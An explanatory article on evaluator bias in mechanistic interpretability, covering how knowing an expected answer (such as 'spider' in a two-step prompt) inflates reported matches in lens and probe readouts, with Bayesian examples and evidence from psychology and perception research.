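# Evaluator bias in reading the internal representations of language models

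## What goes wrong when a reader already knows the answer?

Evaluator bias, in the study of language models, is the tendency of someone inspecting a model's internal activity to report the concept they expected, whether or not the model represents it. The problem arises in mechanistic interpretability, where researchers try to explain a neural network's behaviour from the computations inside it. Many of their experiments use questions with known solutions, so they know the right answer, and usually the steps a person would take to reach it, before they look inside the model. Knowing the answer gives them something definite to look for, but it can also make a vague or accidental result look like a discovery.

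A typical example is the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper by researchers at the AI company Anthropic. To complete it, a person works out that the animal is a spider and then recalls that spiders have eight legs. The number is the intended answer, and "spider" is an intermediate concept, which the task calls for but which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Anyone who looks inside a model while it processes this prompt therefore expects to find "spider". An informed reader is an evaluator, human or model, who knows the intended answer when judging the evidence, and a blinded reader judges the same evidence without knowing the answer. If either reports "spider" when the model does not represent it, the report is a false match.

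### Activations and readouts

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers to predict the next token. Each layer computes an activation at each token position. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes activations as the long lists of numbers between the words that go in and the words that come out. Each list usually holds several thousand numbers, according to *J-Space* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Gemma 3 4B, the small open model in that article, has 34 layers. If each of the 11 words in the spider prompt is one token, a model of that depth produces 374 activations for it.

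An activation is several thousand numbers, too many to judge by eye, so researchers use a readout to turn it into something a person can judge. A lens produces a ranked list of words, in which "spider" might come near the top. The logit lens is the simplest kind and applies the model's final output step to an activation from an earlier layer. The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic used in its spider experiment, first adjusts for the average effect of the layers in between. A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on labelled examples to score one chosen concept. A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation down into a few active features from a very large learned set. The features have no names, so a person or another model has to label each one, often by looking at the passages that activate it most strongly.

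In other readouts, a second language model, the verbalizer, receives an activation from the target model and describes it in sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents one such system. Sentences can express more than a word list, but a verbalizer with access to the target model's input text can infer "spider" from the text without using the activation. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) reports that on some tasks the descriptions seem to add nothing to what the verbalizer could get from that text.

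A concept that a tool finds in a model may come from the tool rather than the model. Goedecke, in *AI interpretability has the same problems as philosophy of mind*, imagines a mind-reader who is fluent in German and studies the brain of someone who is not. From the person's responses to particular letter combinations, the mind-reader could identify a pattern of brain activity that occurs whenever the person sees a German verb. The person still has no idea what a German verb looks like, because the knowledge of German comes from the mind-reader. Similarly, a clever enough probe can find almost any concept in a language model, so researchers keep probes simple. A person who already knows the answer can also read a concept into the model, and is harder to restrict than a probe.

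### How the answer gets in

Knowing the answer can affect a study at three stages: when the researcher chooses what to look at, when someone judges whether a readout matches the answer, and when the researcher concludes from a match that the model uses the concept. A remedy at one stage may do nothing at the others. For example, hiding the answer from the person who judges the word lists helps little if a colleague who knew the answer chose the lists.

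Researchers choose what to look for before they see a readout. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) describes the usual procedure with probes: a researcher hypothesizes what a model could plausibly encode, then tries to extract that information from its activations. A probe for "spider" can only report on spiders. A lens needs no concept in advance, but the researcher still has to choose which activations to read, and *J-Space* shows how much that choice affects the result. It lists the top eight words at each layer from 15 to 30 when Gemma is given the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the logit lens, the lower layers gave words such as "been" and "not", and "spider" appeared only after layer 26. With the Jacobian lens, "spiders" appeared at layer 21, ranked first from layer 22 to 24, and gave way to "legs" and "claws" at layer 25. Someone who knows the answer will be drawn to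 layer 23. At eight words per activation, the 374 activations of the longer spider prompt would give that person almost 3,000 words to search.

There are good reasons to prefer some layers. The Anthropic researchers found that readouts from roughly the first third of a model are noisy and that the last few layers mostly reflect the next word of output. Excluding those layers guards against selection only if the researcher decides to do so before looking at the case in question. Their viewer shows the top-ranked word at every layer and position, but users can also "pin" chosen words and chart their rank, which makes it easy for someone who already expects "spider" to look for it.

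Researchers also commonly expect a model to solve a chained question one step at a time, so that intermediate concepts become readable at earlier layers than the answer. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that most of the support for this view came from two-step questions or synthetic data. When they tested four-step questions in Llama 3 8B, the final answer first became readable at the last token at layer 4.2 on average, while the first intermediate concept became readable at the subject of the question only at layer 5.6. They saw no such inversion on two-step questions, so a researcher who tried only two-step prompts, such as the spider prompt, would have had little reason to doubt the common view.

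Someone then has to decide whether a readout matches the answer. This is easy if the top word is "spider", and nearly as easy if it is "spiders". But if the list contains "web", "legs" and "insect", a reader who knows the answer sees a spider in it, while a blinded reader might see the vocabulary of a nature book. In the Anthropic experiments, the model silently counted the characters in a line of 40, and the lens listed "forty", with 39, 41, 43, "fifty" and "thirty" nearby. A reader who knows the count sees a correct answer with some noise around it, but without the count, the list supports little more than "a number around forty".

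The same researchers say that they cannot make sense of the top words at some layers and positions, and that they do not know whether these words are noise or content they have failed to recognise. A reader who knows the answer can too easily count the lists that fit and dismiss the rest as noise. *J-Space* says of word lists: "A list containing spider looks convincing because we already know the intended answer." Generated text poses a similar problem. Liu and colleagues used Patchscopes, which inserts an activation into a different prompt and lets the model generate text from it. They warn that text from shallow layers may "spuriously overlap with entities of interest", and they report their results with and without filters for such overlap.

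A reader who correctly finds "spider" in an activation may still wrongly conclude that the model uses it to arrive at "8". *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, observes that early work largely assumed such use. It cites experiments in which removing a property that a probe had detected well did not necessarily reduce the model's performance by much. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), still urges care over what the presence of information alone can show.

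Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tried to measure the gap between what a probe can read and what a model uses. They broke down a probe that detects truth in the activations of Gemma 2 9B into sparse-autoencoder features, then removed various sets of features while the model judged statements true or false under an instruction to deceive. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's output changed between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many features the researchers removed. Removing features that mattered mainly to the probe changed about 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. When the researchers chose the features on half of the data and tested them on the other half, the difference narrowed, with shared features changing 12% of the answers and mainly probe-related ones 8.5%. The study covered one model and one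 kind of question, so the size of the effect remains uncertain. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found mismatches in both directions in vision models that count objects. Some activations carried a readable count that no longer affected the prediction, and others affected the prediction although probes recovered little from them.

A model may also reach the right answer without the intermediate concept. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. If her name and "United States" often occur together in the training text, a model can answer correctly without working out the year. They found that 85% of the questions in an earlier dataset allowed such shortcuts. On a set built to exclude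 shortcuts, models appeared to combine the two facts internally about a third as often as on a comparable set that allowed them. The spider prompt seems vulnerable too, since "webs", "legs" and "eight" presumably often appear together in the training text.

Interventions give much better evidence that a model uses a representation. When the Anthropic researchers exchanged the "spider" component of Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step prompts, similar swaps made the expected new answer Sonnet 4.5's top answer in 70% of trials. In another experiment, they gave the model a passage in Spanish, and "Spanish" appeared in the word lists whether the task was to name a famous author in that language or just to continue the text. Exchanging "Spanish" for "French" changed the author from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the continuation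 stayed in Spanish. A reader who found "Spanish" in the word lists for the second task would have matched it correctly to the passage, but would have been wrong to infer that the model relied on it to continue the text.

### When prior knowledge is legitimate

None of this makes it wrong to use what one knows. A researcher who knows how people solve the spider question has good reason to test for "spider", and a specialist will recognise things in a readout that a novice misses. Bayes' theorem shows where that knowledge belongs:

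odds after the report = odds before the report × (chance of the report if the concept is present ÷ chance of the report if it is absent)

The odds before the report express how likely the model is to represent "spider", given only background knowledge. The ratio in brackets measures how much the report changes those odds, and it depends on the reader's habits. The invented figures below show this effect for two readers who both start from even odds.

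| | Blinded reader | Informed reader |
|---|---|---|
| Reports a match when the concept is present | 69% | 93% |
| Reports a match when the concept is absent | 31% | 69% |
| Probability of the concept after "match" | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| Probability of the concept after "no match" | 0.31 | 0.18 |

For the blinded reader the ratio is 0.69 ÷ 0.31, or about 2.2, so a "match" raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.69. For the informed reader it is 0.93 ÷ 0.69, or about 1.35, so a "match" raises the probability only to 0.57. The informed reader misses fewer real cases, but each "match" is weaker evidence because this reader also says "match" most of the time when there is nothing to find. In signal detection theory, the two readers have about the same sensitivity but differ in criterion, which is how readily they say "present". An informed "no match" is stronger evidence than a blinded one, because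 failing to find "spider" when fully expecting it counts heavily against its being there.

The mistake is to treat the informed reader's "match" as evidence as strong as the blinded reader's. For a single readout, the resulting error is modest, with a belief of 0.69 where 0.57 is justified. The error grows as matches accumulate. Five matches that bear on the same question, with independent errors, would justify a probability of 0.98 if they came from the blinded reader but 0.82 if they came from the informed one. The informed reader also inflates simple counts. Given 100 prompts, with the concept present in half of them, the blinded reader would report 50 matches on average and the informed reader 81.

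Strong prior knowledge does not correct this mistake. Suppose that earlier experiments on similar questions justify a probability of 0.80 that the model represents the intermediate concept. An informed reader's "match" should raise this to 0.84. A researcher who gives it the weight of a blinded report will raise it to 0.90, because the expectation is counted twice, once in the starting probability and again in the judgement of the readout. Correcting for this requires knowing how often informed readers report a match when the concept is absent (69% in the invented example). Researchers can't measure that rate with prompts like the spider question, which they choose because they expect the concept to be present.

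## Do people report what they expect to find?

A simple experiment could measure how much knowing the expected answer changes what people report. Researchers would show two groups the same word lists, read out from a language model's activations, and tell only one group the expected answer. Some of the lists would come from activations that do not represent the expected concept. If the informed group reported more matches on those lists, the difference would be the effect of knowing the answer. No published experiment appears to have done this, so nobody knows how often informed readers report a concept that the activations do not represent.

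The available evidence is indirect because it comes from other tasks. People who judge AI answers and explanations often favour what they already believe, and experimenters who expect a result are more likely to get it. A similar effect is therefore likely in interpretability, especially where readouts are vague, but this evidence does not show how large it would be.

### People reading activations

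The closest study is *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021), which tested whether single neurons in BERT, an early language model from Google, have meanings that people can recognise. A neuron here is one of the 768 numbers in an activation. For each neuron, the researchers took the ten sentences in a dataset that gave it the highest values, and two annotators looked for something the ten had in common, such as a phrase or a similar length. The annotators also judged sets of ten random sentences, without knowing which were random.

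Both annotators found a pattern in 4 of the 29 random sets (14%), and one of the two found a pattern in another 11 (38%). On average, an annotator saw a pattern in about a third of the random sets. Some of these patterns were real, since ten random passages from Wikipedia can easily share a topic, but none of them was evidence about a neuron.

Both annotators found a pattern in 20 of the 25 cases where the sentences went with actual neurons. Another weakness of these patterns was that they depended on the dataset. The top sentences for neuron 221 were questions about the meaning of songs when they came from the question site Quora, but began with dates when they came from Wikipedia. The annotators described the sentences correctly, but anyone who had concluded from the Quora sentences that the neuron stood for song titles would have had to drop the idea after seeing the Wikipedia ones.

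The annotators had no particular answer to look for, so the study shows how blinded readers behave but not how expecting an answer would affect them. Their task was also looser than looking for a single concept such as "spider", because they could report any pattern and so had far more chances to find one. Someone looking for a single concept should make fewer false matches, unless knowing the answer makes them accept weaker evidence.

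*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop in which the readers did have expectations. Thirteen philosophy graduate students with no background in machine-learning research learned to use the logit lens on Llama 3.1 8B, then explored their own questions. One student looked for gender stereotypes by giving the model the pairs "man: woman", "king: queen" and "actor: actress", followed by "pilot:". The word "steward" ranked high in several places before the model settled on "co", presumably the start of "copilot". Another student, looking for rhymes in a "roses are red" verse, noticed the fragments "uu" and "aroo" in the middle layers, ahead of the final rhyming word. A reader who wasn't looking for rhymes might well have dismissed those fragments as noise.

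Nine of the ten students who completed the exercise found signs of something interesting in their own prompts. This success rate is weak evidence of accuracy, because each student chose the prompt, knew what would count as a success and judged the result. The student with the rhymes also had to revise the prompt before it produced the intended contrast. Some revision is normal with the logit lens, which works best when the next word is easy to predict, but each revision gives the researcher another chance to get the expected list. Several students said they trusted the lens because of their contact with the instructors, not because of anything in its output.

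Lincroft and colleagues later built a browser tool for non-experts and, in an experiment with 61 people, compared how much it and another teaching tool taught them about language models. The results were inconclusive. The experiment could not have shown an effect of expectation, because the tool's guided exercises give the hypothesis and the interpretation before the learner runs anything, so every learner knew what to expect. The researchers also note that almost all evidence on how people read interpretability output comes from other methods, mostly those that highlight the parts of an input that influenced a prediction.

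### People judging AI answers and explanations

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied people who learned an answer before examining the evidence, much as an informed reader does. They were researching scalable oversight, which aims to let people check AI systems that know more than they do. In one experiment, 106 freelancers worked through 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. For each question, they estimated the probability of each answer, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and gave a new estimate. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final estimate. They knew that GPT-4 was right most of the time but not always. It was right on 75% of the questions.

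Participants had good reason to move towards the AI's answer when they first saw it, since it was much more likely to be right than they were. Their research should then have exposed some of the AI's mistakes, but on average they were more confident in its answer afterwards, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became more confident whenever they found support for any of the AI's claims, whether or not the claim settled the question. A reader who sees "web" and "legs" in a word list and becomes surer of "spider" may be making the same mistake.

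Participants moved less towards wrong answers than towards right ones, so the evidence did have some effect. The experiment also had no randomised group that did the research without seeing the AI's answer, so it can't separate confirmation bias from the difficulty of the questions. Misleading search results could make anyone more confident in a wrong answer. Ten more people worked without an AI answer and got 73% of the questions right, about the same as the participants who saw one. Two of the ten did better than all 106 main participants and two did worse than almost all of them, so the group is too small and varied to show whether confirmation bias played a part.

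Recchia and colleagues tried several countermeasures, with little success:

- **Research questions.** Half of the 106 participants received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, that might help them check its answer. They scored 73%, against 74% for the others. Experts judged that only about 40% of the suggested questions would help a non-expert.
- **Money.** The second wave of participants earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer, but they too became more confident in wrong answers after their research.
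- **Arguments for both answers.** In a separate experiment, 192 people discussed four questions each with GPT-3.5, and half of them first read its arguments for both possible answers. They moved less towards the AI's preferred answer and did better on questions that it got wrong, although the researchers had not planned this last analysis in advance. Their overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

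Showing both arguments is the most promising of these for reading activations, since it would be easy to ask a reader to argue for "ant" as well as "spider". But the people who read both arguments gave less accurate probabilities overall, probably because they trusted the AI less and it was usually right. An informed reader faces the same trade-off, because becoming more doubtful will also make them miss some concepts that the model does represent.

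The questions in these experiments had definite answers that a good search could find. A researcher interpreting a list of loosely related words usually has no definite answer to check against, so expectations can influence the interpretation more.

*On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* (González, Rogers and Søgaard, 2021) included the control group that the oversight experiment lacked. Belief bias is the tendency to judge a statement by prior belief instead of by the strength of the argument for it. To see how it affects people who study AI models, the researchers asked 123 online participants to predict which words in a passage a model would choose as the answer to a question, whether or not that answer was right. One model answered about 75% of the questions correctly. The researchers had trained the other to return the first place in the passage where the last word of the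 question appeared, and it was right about 15% of the time.

Different groups saw the passage either with no explanation or with highlighting on the ten words that one of two methods ranked as most influential on the model. Everyone saw the model's actual answer after each question, and the researchers discarded the first 15 questions as practice.

| Highlighting | Poor model: participant predicted its answer | Poor model: participant gave the true answer | Good model: participant predicted its answer |
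|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 48% | 45% |
| Integrated gradients | 58% | 22% | 84% |
| Plain gradients | 69% | 6% | 79% |

Without highlighting, participants gave the true answer three times as often as the poor model's answer, even though they had repeatedly seen how that model behaved. With highlighting, most of them could predict its mistakes. Clear evidence can overcome an expectation, which is encouraging for readouts that clearly indicate one concept. But in many cases the highlighted words are in or near the model's answer, and a word list from a middle layer is often much harder to interpret.

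The choice of model also changed which method looked better. Integrated gradients did better on the good model, and plain gradients did better on the poor one. When a model behaves as people expect, they can predict its answers by solving the questions themselves, so the test partly measures their own knowledge. The spider prompt has the same weakness, because a person who reports "spider" may have worked it out from the question rather than read it in the activation.

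Older research on image classifiers found that people tend to accept a model's predictions whether or not they are correct. In *HIVE* (2021), participants saw one prediction at a time with a visual explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. With GradCAM, a method that marks the image regions that mattered most to the prediction, they believed 72.4% of correct predictions about bird photographs and 67.2% of incorrect ones. By Bayes' theorem, a participant's judgment of "correct" multiplied the odds that the prediction was correct by 72.4 ÷ 67.2, or about 1.08, which raises a probability of 0.50 to only 0.52. Participants with GradCAM did somewhat better on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday images, where they believed 70.8% of correct predictions and 55.2% of incorrect ones. With BagNet, another explanation method, the ImageNet figures were 66.0% and 64.4%.

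*HIVE* calls this confirmation bias, but its design does not establish the cause. The study removed the category names so that participants could not rely on what they knew, which also left them with little to expect beyond the model being right. It had no comparison group without explanations, and a general habit of saying "correct" when unsure would produce the same figures. In signal detection terms, participants had low sensitivity and a lenient criterion, and the study can't show how much of the leniency came from expectation.

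People can also overlook errors because they have too much to look at. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2018) ran randomised experiments with 3,800 participants. The models participants saw worked identically but differed in how much of their workings was visible. Participants who could see inside the model were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because of information overload. A lens display with hundreds of word lists could have the same effect, so an experiment on the effect of expectation would have to give informed and blinded readers the same amount of material.

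Agreement between readers does not solve the problem either. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) asked 80 people to read a model's step-by-step reasoning and identify which steps depended on which. Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Even when a substantial majority chose the same answer, it was right only 40% of the time. The study did not vary what participants expected, but the result suggests that readers can agree on a plausible but wrong account of a model. Likewise, several informed readers may all find "spider" because they all know the answer.

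People can also score well on a test of interpreting features without understanding the feature. In a common test for vision models, people see images that strongly activate a feature and images that barely activate it, then choose which of two new images contains the feature. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) gives an example in which the weakly activating images make it obvious that the feature is not a corn detector. A participant can rule out the new image that resembles them without knowing what the feature does detect. As a control, the researchers replaced the strongly activating images with uninformative ones. People who had relied on understanding the feature should then fall to 50%, the rate for guessing, while those who had relied on elimination could still do well.

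Such problems may also affect which tools researchers develop. Herman (2017) argues in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* that people trust and understand models better when the models match their expectations, and that human evaluation can therefore favour a convincing explanation over a faithful one. If journals publish mainly the methods with the best scores, later researchers will copy them. Herman reports no experiment, but the concern applies directly to lenses. A lens that shows "spider" for the spider prompt looks better than one that shows a strange list, even if the list is closer to what the model computes.

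### Experimenters who expect a result

Psychologists have studied the influence of researchers' expectations most closely since the 1960s, when Robert Rosenthal ran a long series of experiments on it. In the best known, he and Kermit Fode had students train rats that the students believed were "bright" or "dull". According to the teaching unit *Confirmation Bias*, the rats were genetically identical, but by the end of the study their performance differed in line with the students' expectations.

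Those expectations affected how the students trained the animals, and so changed the animals' behaviour. By contrast, a researcher's expectations do not change the activations that a given model computes for a given prompt. The researcher can still influence the result by choosing the prompt, rewording it until the expected word appears, or judging the readout generously.

Some of the clearest evidence that an experimenter's belief can produce a result comes from research on social priming, in which psychologists try to change people's behaviour with indirect cues. The Association for Psychological Science's *Experimenters’ Expectations May Shape Priming Results* describes five experiments by Erin Heerey and Thandiwe Gilder on cues meant to make people feel powerful or powerless. In the first, a computer randomly assigned participants to the role of "boss" or "employee", and the researchers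 found no effect of priming on a later task. In the other four, the experimenters entered a condition into the computer and believed that the participant would receive it, but half of the time the computer gave the opposite one. The results followed the experimenters' beliefs more closely than the cues participants had received.

This design separates a person's belief from the true condition, as a test of activation readers would need to do. Researchers could tell readers that every list came from the spider prompt when half came from a prompt about something else. But Heerey and Gilder's results do not predict what such a test would find, because their experimenters probably influenced participants through their manner. Participants rated the experimenters as friendlier and more trustworthy when the experimenters thought the participant was in the high-power condition. Heerey and Gilder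 also caution that their findings do not invalidate earlier priming research.

Reading an activation is more like scoring a video. Observer bias, as the same teaching unit defines it, occurs when expectations alter how researchers perceive or score their material, rather than how the subjects behave. In its example, Tuyttens and colleagues (2014) asked students to rate the sociability of pigs in video recordings. The students gave higher ratings to pigs they believed came from a line bred for social behaviour, although the videos were identical. The difference could only have come from the students, since they never met the pigs.

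The pig study is the closest match in this evidence to the conditions of interpretability research. The students scored the same material under both labels, the scoring was subjective, and the students knew from the label what to expect. But the scores don't show whether the students saw the pigs as more social or only rated them higher, perhaps because they thought their teachers wanted higher scores. Researchers who read activations usually have their own reasons to prefer a result, such as a hypothesis they have already defended, and those reasons could affect them more or less strongly than a teacher's wishes affect a student.

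The effects are probably smaller elsewhere. Klein, Doyen and colleagues (2012) report in *Low Hopes, High Expectations* that Rosenthal found effects of experimenters' expectations on many kinds of measurement, including reaction times and the interpretation of inkblots. He also recognised that average responses in some experiments on learning, drugs and the measurement of sensations might be "only trivially" affected. A vague word list is open to interpretation, like an inkblot. Checking whether the exact word "spider" appears among the top eight words leaves almost nothing to interpret, and a computer can do it. Reaction times are also objective, but an experimenter can still affect them by encouraging the person being tested, which an evaluator cannot do with an activation.

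An objective score still depends on choices the researcher made beforehand. Rosenthal hoped that computers would one day replace experimenters, but he pointed out that someone would still have to program them. In interpretability, a program may count matches perfectly, but the researcher who wrote it chose the layers and decided whether "spiders", "web" or "tarantula" counted as matches.

Collecting more data does not remove this bias. Klein and colleagues explain that an experimenter's expectations can create a false difference between conditions, whereas influences that affect every condition equally only add noise. A larger sample makes the false difference easier to detect. An informed reader who judges 1,000 lists instead of 100 will estimate the rate of matches more precisely, but the estimate will still include false matches.

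Published papers often omit details readers need to judge the risk. Klein and colleagues examined 346 experimental studies from two leading psychology journals and found that most of the offline ones did not make clear whether an experimenter was present. Often, readers also could not tell whether a study was double-blind, meaning that neither participants nor experimenters knew who was in which condition. An interpretability paper has a similar gap if it reports that readouts matched the expected concept but omits who judged the match and what they knew.

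Even with that information, readers may not correct for the bias. In a series of experiments, people accepted that scientists can be more biased when their results fit their original hypothesis, yet they were no more sceptical of such results. This held even when they read descriptions of studies that other researchers had shown to be biased. They did correct for financial incentives. Similarly, someone might distrust a company's claim that its model is safe, but accept without much question its researchers' report that they looked for a representation of "spider" in the model and found it.

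## Does knowing the answer change what is seen or only what is judged?

The students who scored the pig videos gave higher marks to animals with a "social" label, but we cannot tell from the marks whether the pigs looked more sociable to them. Philosophers and psychologists have long argued about whether beliefs, desires or expectations can directly influence what a person perceives, rather than what the person judges, an effect called cognitive penetration. If it occurs, telling a reader that the answer is "spider" might change how a word list looks. Otherwise, the list looks the same and the reader only interprets it more generously.

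Researchers still disagree about whether beliefs can directly alter what people see. Many of the reported cases have more ordinary explanations, such as effects on judgement, attention or memory, and these would be enough to make a reader who knows the answer report false matches. Withholding the answer guards against all of these effects, including any on vision itself, so telling them apart matters mainly for remedies in which the reader still knows the answer.

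### Theory-laden observation

In 1958, the philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson asked whether Tycho Brahe, who thought the Sun circled the Earth, and Johannes Kepler, who thought the Earth moved, saw the same thing at dawn. Their eyes received the same light, but Hanson argued that in an important sense Brahe saw the Sun rise while Kepler saw the Earth turn. Thomas Kuhn made a similar claim in 1962 about scientists before and after a scientific revolution. If observation is "theory-laden" in this way, scientists can't use it as a neutral test between theories, because each side's observations already contain some of its theory.

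Pylyshyn (1999), in *Is vision continuous with cognition?*, notes that major disagreements remained about how closely vision is tied to the rest of thought. He writes that Hanson, Kuhn and others often cited the New Look experiments, which the psychologist Jerome Bruner started in 1947. Bruner's first paper prompted about 300 experiments in ten years. In the New Look experiments, poor children overestimated the size of coins compared with richer children. People needed a much longer glimpse to recognise an impossible playing card, such as a black ace of hearts, than a normal one. People shown a "B" with gaps in it, which could equally be a "13", tended to report a letter or a number depending on which they had been led to expect.

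The New Look lost support when other researchers examined its methods. Firestone and Scholl noted in *Cognition does not affect perception* (2016) that follow-up studies could reproduce the coin effect only when people judged the coin's size from memory, not while looking at it. This suggests that the effect changed what people remembered or concluded, not what they saw.

In philosophy, the main exchange was between Jerry Fodor and Paul Churchland in the 1980s. Fodor pointed to visual illusions such as the Müller-Lyer, in which two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even to someone who has measured them. He argued that if knowledge could change what people see, it should correct the illusion. He concluded that people with different theories can still share observations. Churchland replied that people can deliberately switch between the two interpretations of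 an ambiguous figure, such as a line drawing of a cube whose front face could be either of two squares. He thought they did so by changing their assumptions about the object.

Later experiments favoured a simpler explanation of the switching. Firestone and Scholl explain that the cube flips when a person attends to a different corner, because attended surfaces tend to look closer. The person's assumptions may change at the same moment, but the shift of attention causes the flip. This weakens Churchland's example but doesn't prove Fodor right in general, because the fact that one belief fails to correct an illusion doesn't show that beliefs never affect vision.

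### Pylyshyn's closed system

Pylyshyn accepted that knowledge affects what people believe they are looking at, but argued that it cannot influence how one substantial part of visual processing, which he called early vision, works. Early vision computes most of the specifically visual properties of a scene, including the three-dimensional shape of surfaces. Beliefs can act before early vision, by directing attention to a place or object, and after it, when people draw on memory to identify and evaluate what they have seen.

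Under his strict definition, a system is cognitively penetrable if a person's beliefs and goals can change its output in a way that makes sense given their content. Solving a crossword meets this test because new information changes the answer in a logical way. An increase in the strength of a visual signal doesn't, even if the person chose to attend to the signal, because the change has no logical connection to what the person believes.

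Two replies from 1999 questioned how much this protects perception from the influence of knowledge. Moore (1999), in *Cognitive impenetrability of early vision does not imply cognitive impenetrability of perception*, objected that early vision is at best one component of perception, so knowledge could affect perception even if it cannot affect early vision. Egeth (1999), in *The cognitive impenetrability of visual perception*, compared the thesis to a 1960s argument that attention to distinctive visual features can influence vision but readiness for a particular meaning cannot. He added that newer work gave attention to locations a special role in perception.

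Moore's objection is especially relevant to word lists. Early vision might supply the shapes of the letters in "web", but recognising the word and connecting it with spiders require memory. Even on Pylyshyn's view, in which expectations can't make a reader see letters that aren't there, they can affect almost every step that matters in reading activations, including the decision that "web", "legs" and "insect" point to "spider".

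### Six ways to mistake a judgement for a perception

A second wave of experiments began in the 1990s. Firestone and Scholl counted more than 175 papers since 1995 that reported effects of beliefs, desires, emotions or abilities on what people see. They argued that none provided compelling evidence of cognitive penetration, and that six pitfalls could explain most of the reports.

Firestone and Scholl call one pitfall an overly confirmatory research strategy. Researchers usually check that an effect appears where their theory predicts it, but seldom check that it disappears where the theory says it should. Their test for this is named after El Greco, who painted unusually elongated figures. Some people once supposed that an eye defect made the world look stretched to him, but the defect would have stretched his view of the canvas too. A figure painted with normal proportions would have looked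 as stretched to him as the person posing for it, so the defect would have left no trace in the painting.

Firestone and Scholl applied this reasoning to a report that thinking about one's unethical actions makes the world look darker. In the original experiment, people rated the brightness of a room by choosing a number. Firestone and Scholl replaced the numbers with patches of grey. If everything looked darker, the patches should have looked darker too, and people should have chosen the same patch as anyone else. But people who had thought about an unethical action chose a darker patch, so the effect must have had a cause other than a change in perception.

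With this test, a successful replication counts against the perceptual explanation, so researchers don't have to rely on a null result, which could just mean that their experiment was too small. But the test works only if the supposed distortion affects the object and the measuring scale equally. One group of critics raised this point about an experiment in which people held a wide rod and judged the width of a doorway-like gap by adjusting a second gap to match. They said that people meant to walk only through the first gap. Firestone and Scholl answered that they had asked participants to imagine walking through both.

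Another pitfall is confusing perception with judgement. People who had thrown a heavy ball at a target gave larger estimates of its distance than people who had thrown a light one. When other researchers varied the instructions, the difference appeared only among people told to take non-visual factors into account, not among those asked how far away the target looked. People who did badly at darts judged the target to be smaller, but not if the researchers had told them beforehand that the darts were faulty, which gave them another explanation for their misses.

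People may also work out what an experiment is for and adjust their answers, which Firestone and Scholl call demand and response bias. In one study, people wearing a heavy backpack judged a hill to be steeper, but the effect disappeared when researchers told participants that the backpack held monitoring equipment. In follow-up work, over 75% of people given an unexplained backpack guessed that it was meant to alter their estimates, and only participants who stated the hypothesis showed the effect. Similarly, a reader of activations who receives the expected answer along with a word list can guess which report would please the researcher.

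Sometimes the materials differ in simple visual features as well as in meaning. Photographs of a Black face and a white face can have the same average brightness, but the Black face looks darker. Some researchers attributed this to knowledge about race. Firestone and Scholl blurred the photographs until most people thought both faces were the same race. Those people still judged the image made from the Black face to be darker, so the pattern of light and shade can produce the difference on its own. The same problem would arise in interpretability if a study compared lists from the spider prompt with lists that contain fewer complete words. Readers might report more matches in the spider lists just because those lists are easier to read.

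Attention is another possible explanation. Objects can look larger, clearer or closer when people attend to them, whatever their reason for doing so. Golfers who putt well judge the hole to be bigger, but not if something hides it as they strike the ball. Firestone and Scholl treat shifts of attention as changes to the input of vision, much like eye movements. They admit that fewer experiments support this explanation than support the other five. It is probably important for a reader with hundreds of word lists on a screen, because knowing the answer tells them where to look.

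The pitfall most relevant to reading activations is confusing perception with memory. In one study, people saw strings of letters for about a twentieth of a second and had to say whether each was a word. They were more accurate with words related to morality, so the researchers concluded that moral content enters awareness more easily. But the moral words were also related to one another, as "crime", "guilty" and "jail" are, and the comparison words were not. Reading one word makes related words easier to retrieve from memory, an effect called semantic priming. Firestone and Scholl repeated the experiment with words about clothing and words about transport. The advantage was 8.6 percentage points for clothing and 4.3 for transport, compared with 3.9 for moral words, so morality seemed to have no special role.

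Priming can affect a reader who has no wish to find anything. Telling a reader "spider" activates "web", "legs" and "silk" in memory before the list appears, so the reader will recognise those words more easily than "been" or "not". The reader may honestly report that the spider-related words stood out.

### The replies

The journal published Firestone and Scholl's article with 34 commentaries, many of which defended particular effects. In one of the strongest, Witzel, Olkkonen and Gegenfurtner described experiments in which people adjusted the colour of a pictured banana until it looked grey. The participants made it slightly blue, as if a truly grey banana still looked a little yellow. The images started in random colours, so participants couldn't simply adjust in one habitual direction. Objects without a typical colour, such as a striped sock, showed no such shift.

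Witzel and colleagues explained the effect with Bayes' theorem. The signal from the eye is uncertain, so the visual system combines it with prior knowledge that bananas are yellow. This would be sensible, but the double counting described in the background section could then start before a reader had made any judgement.

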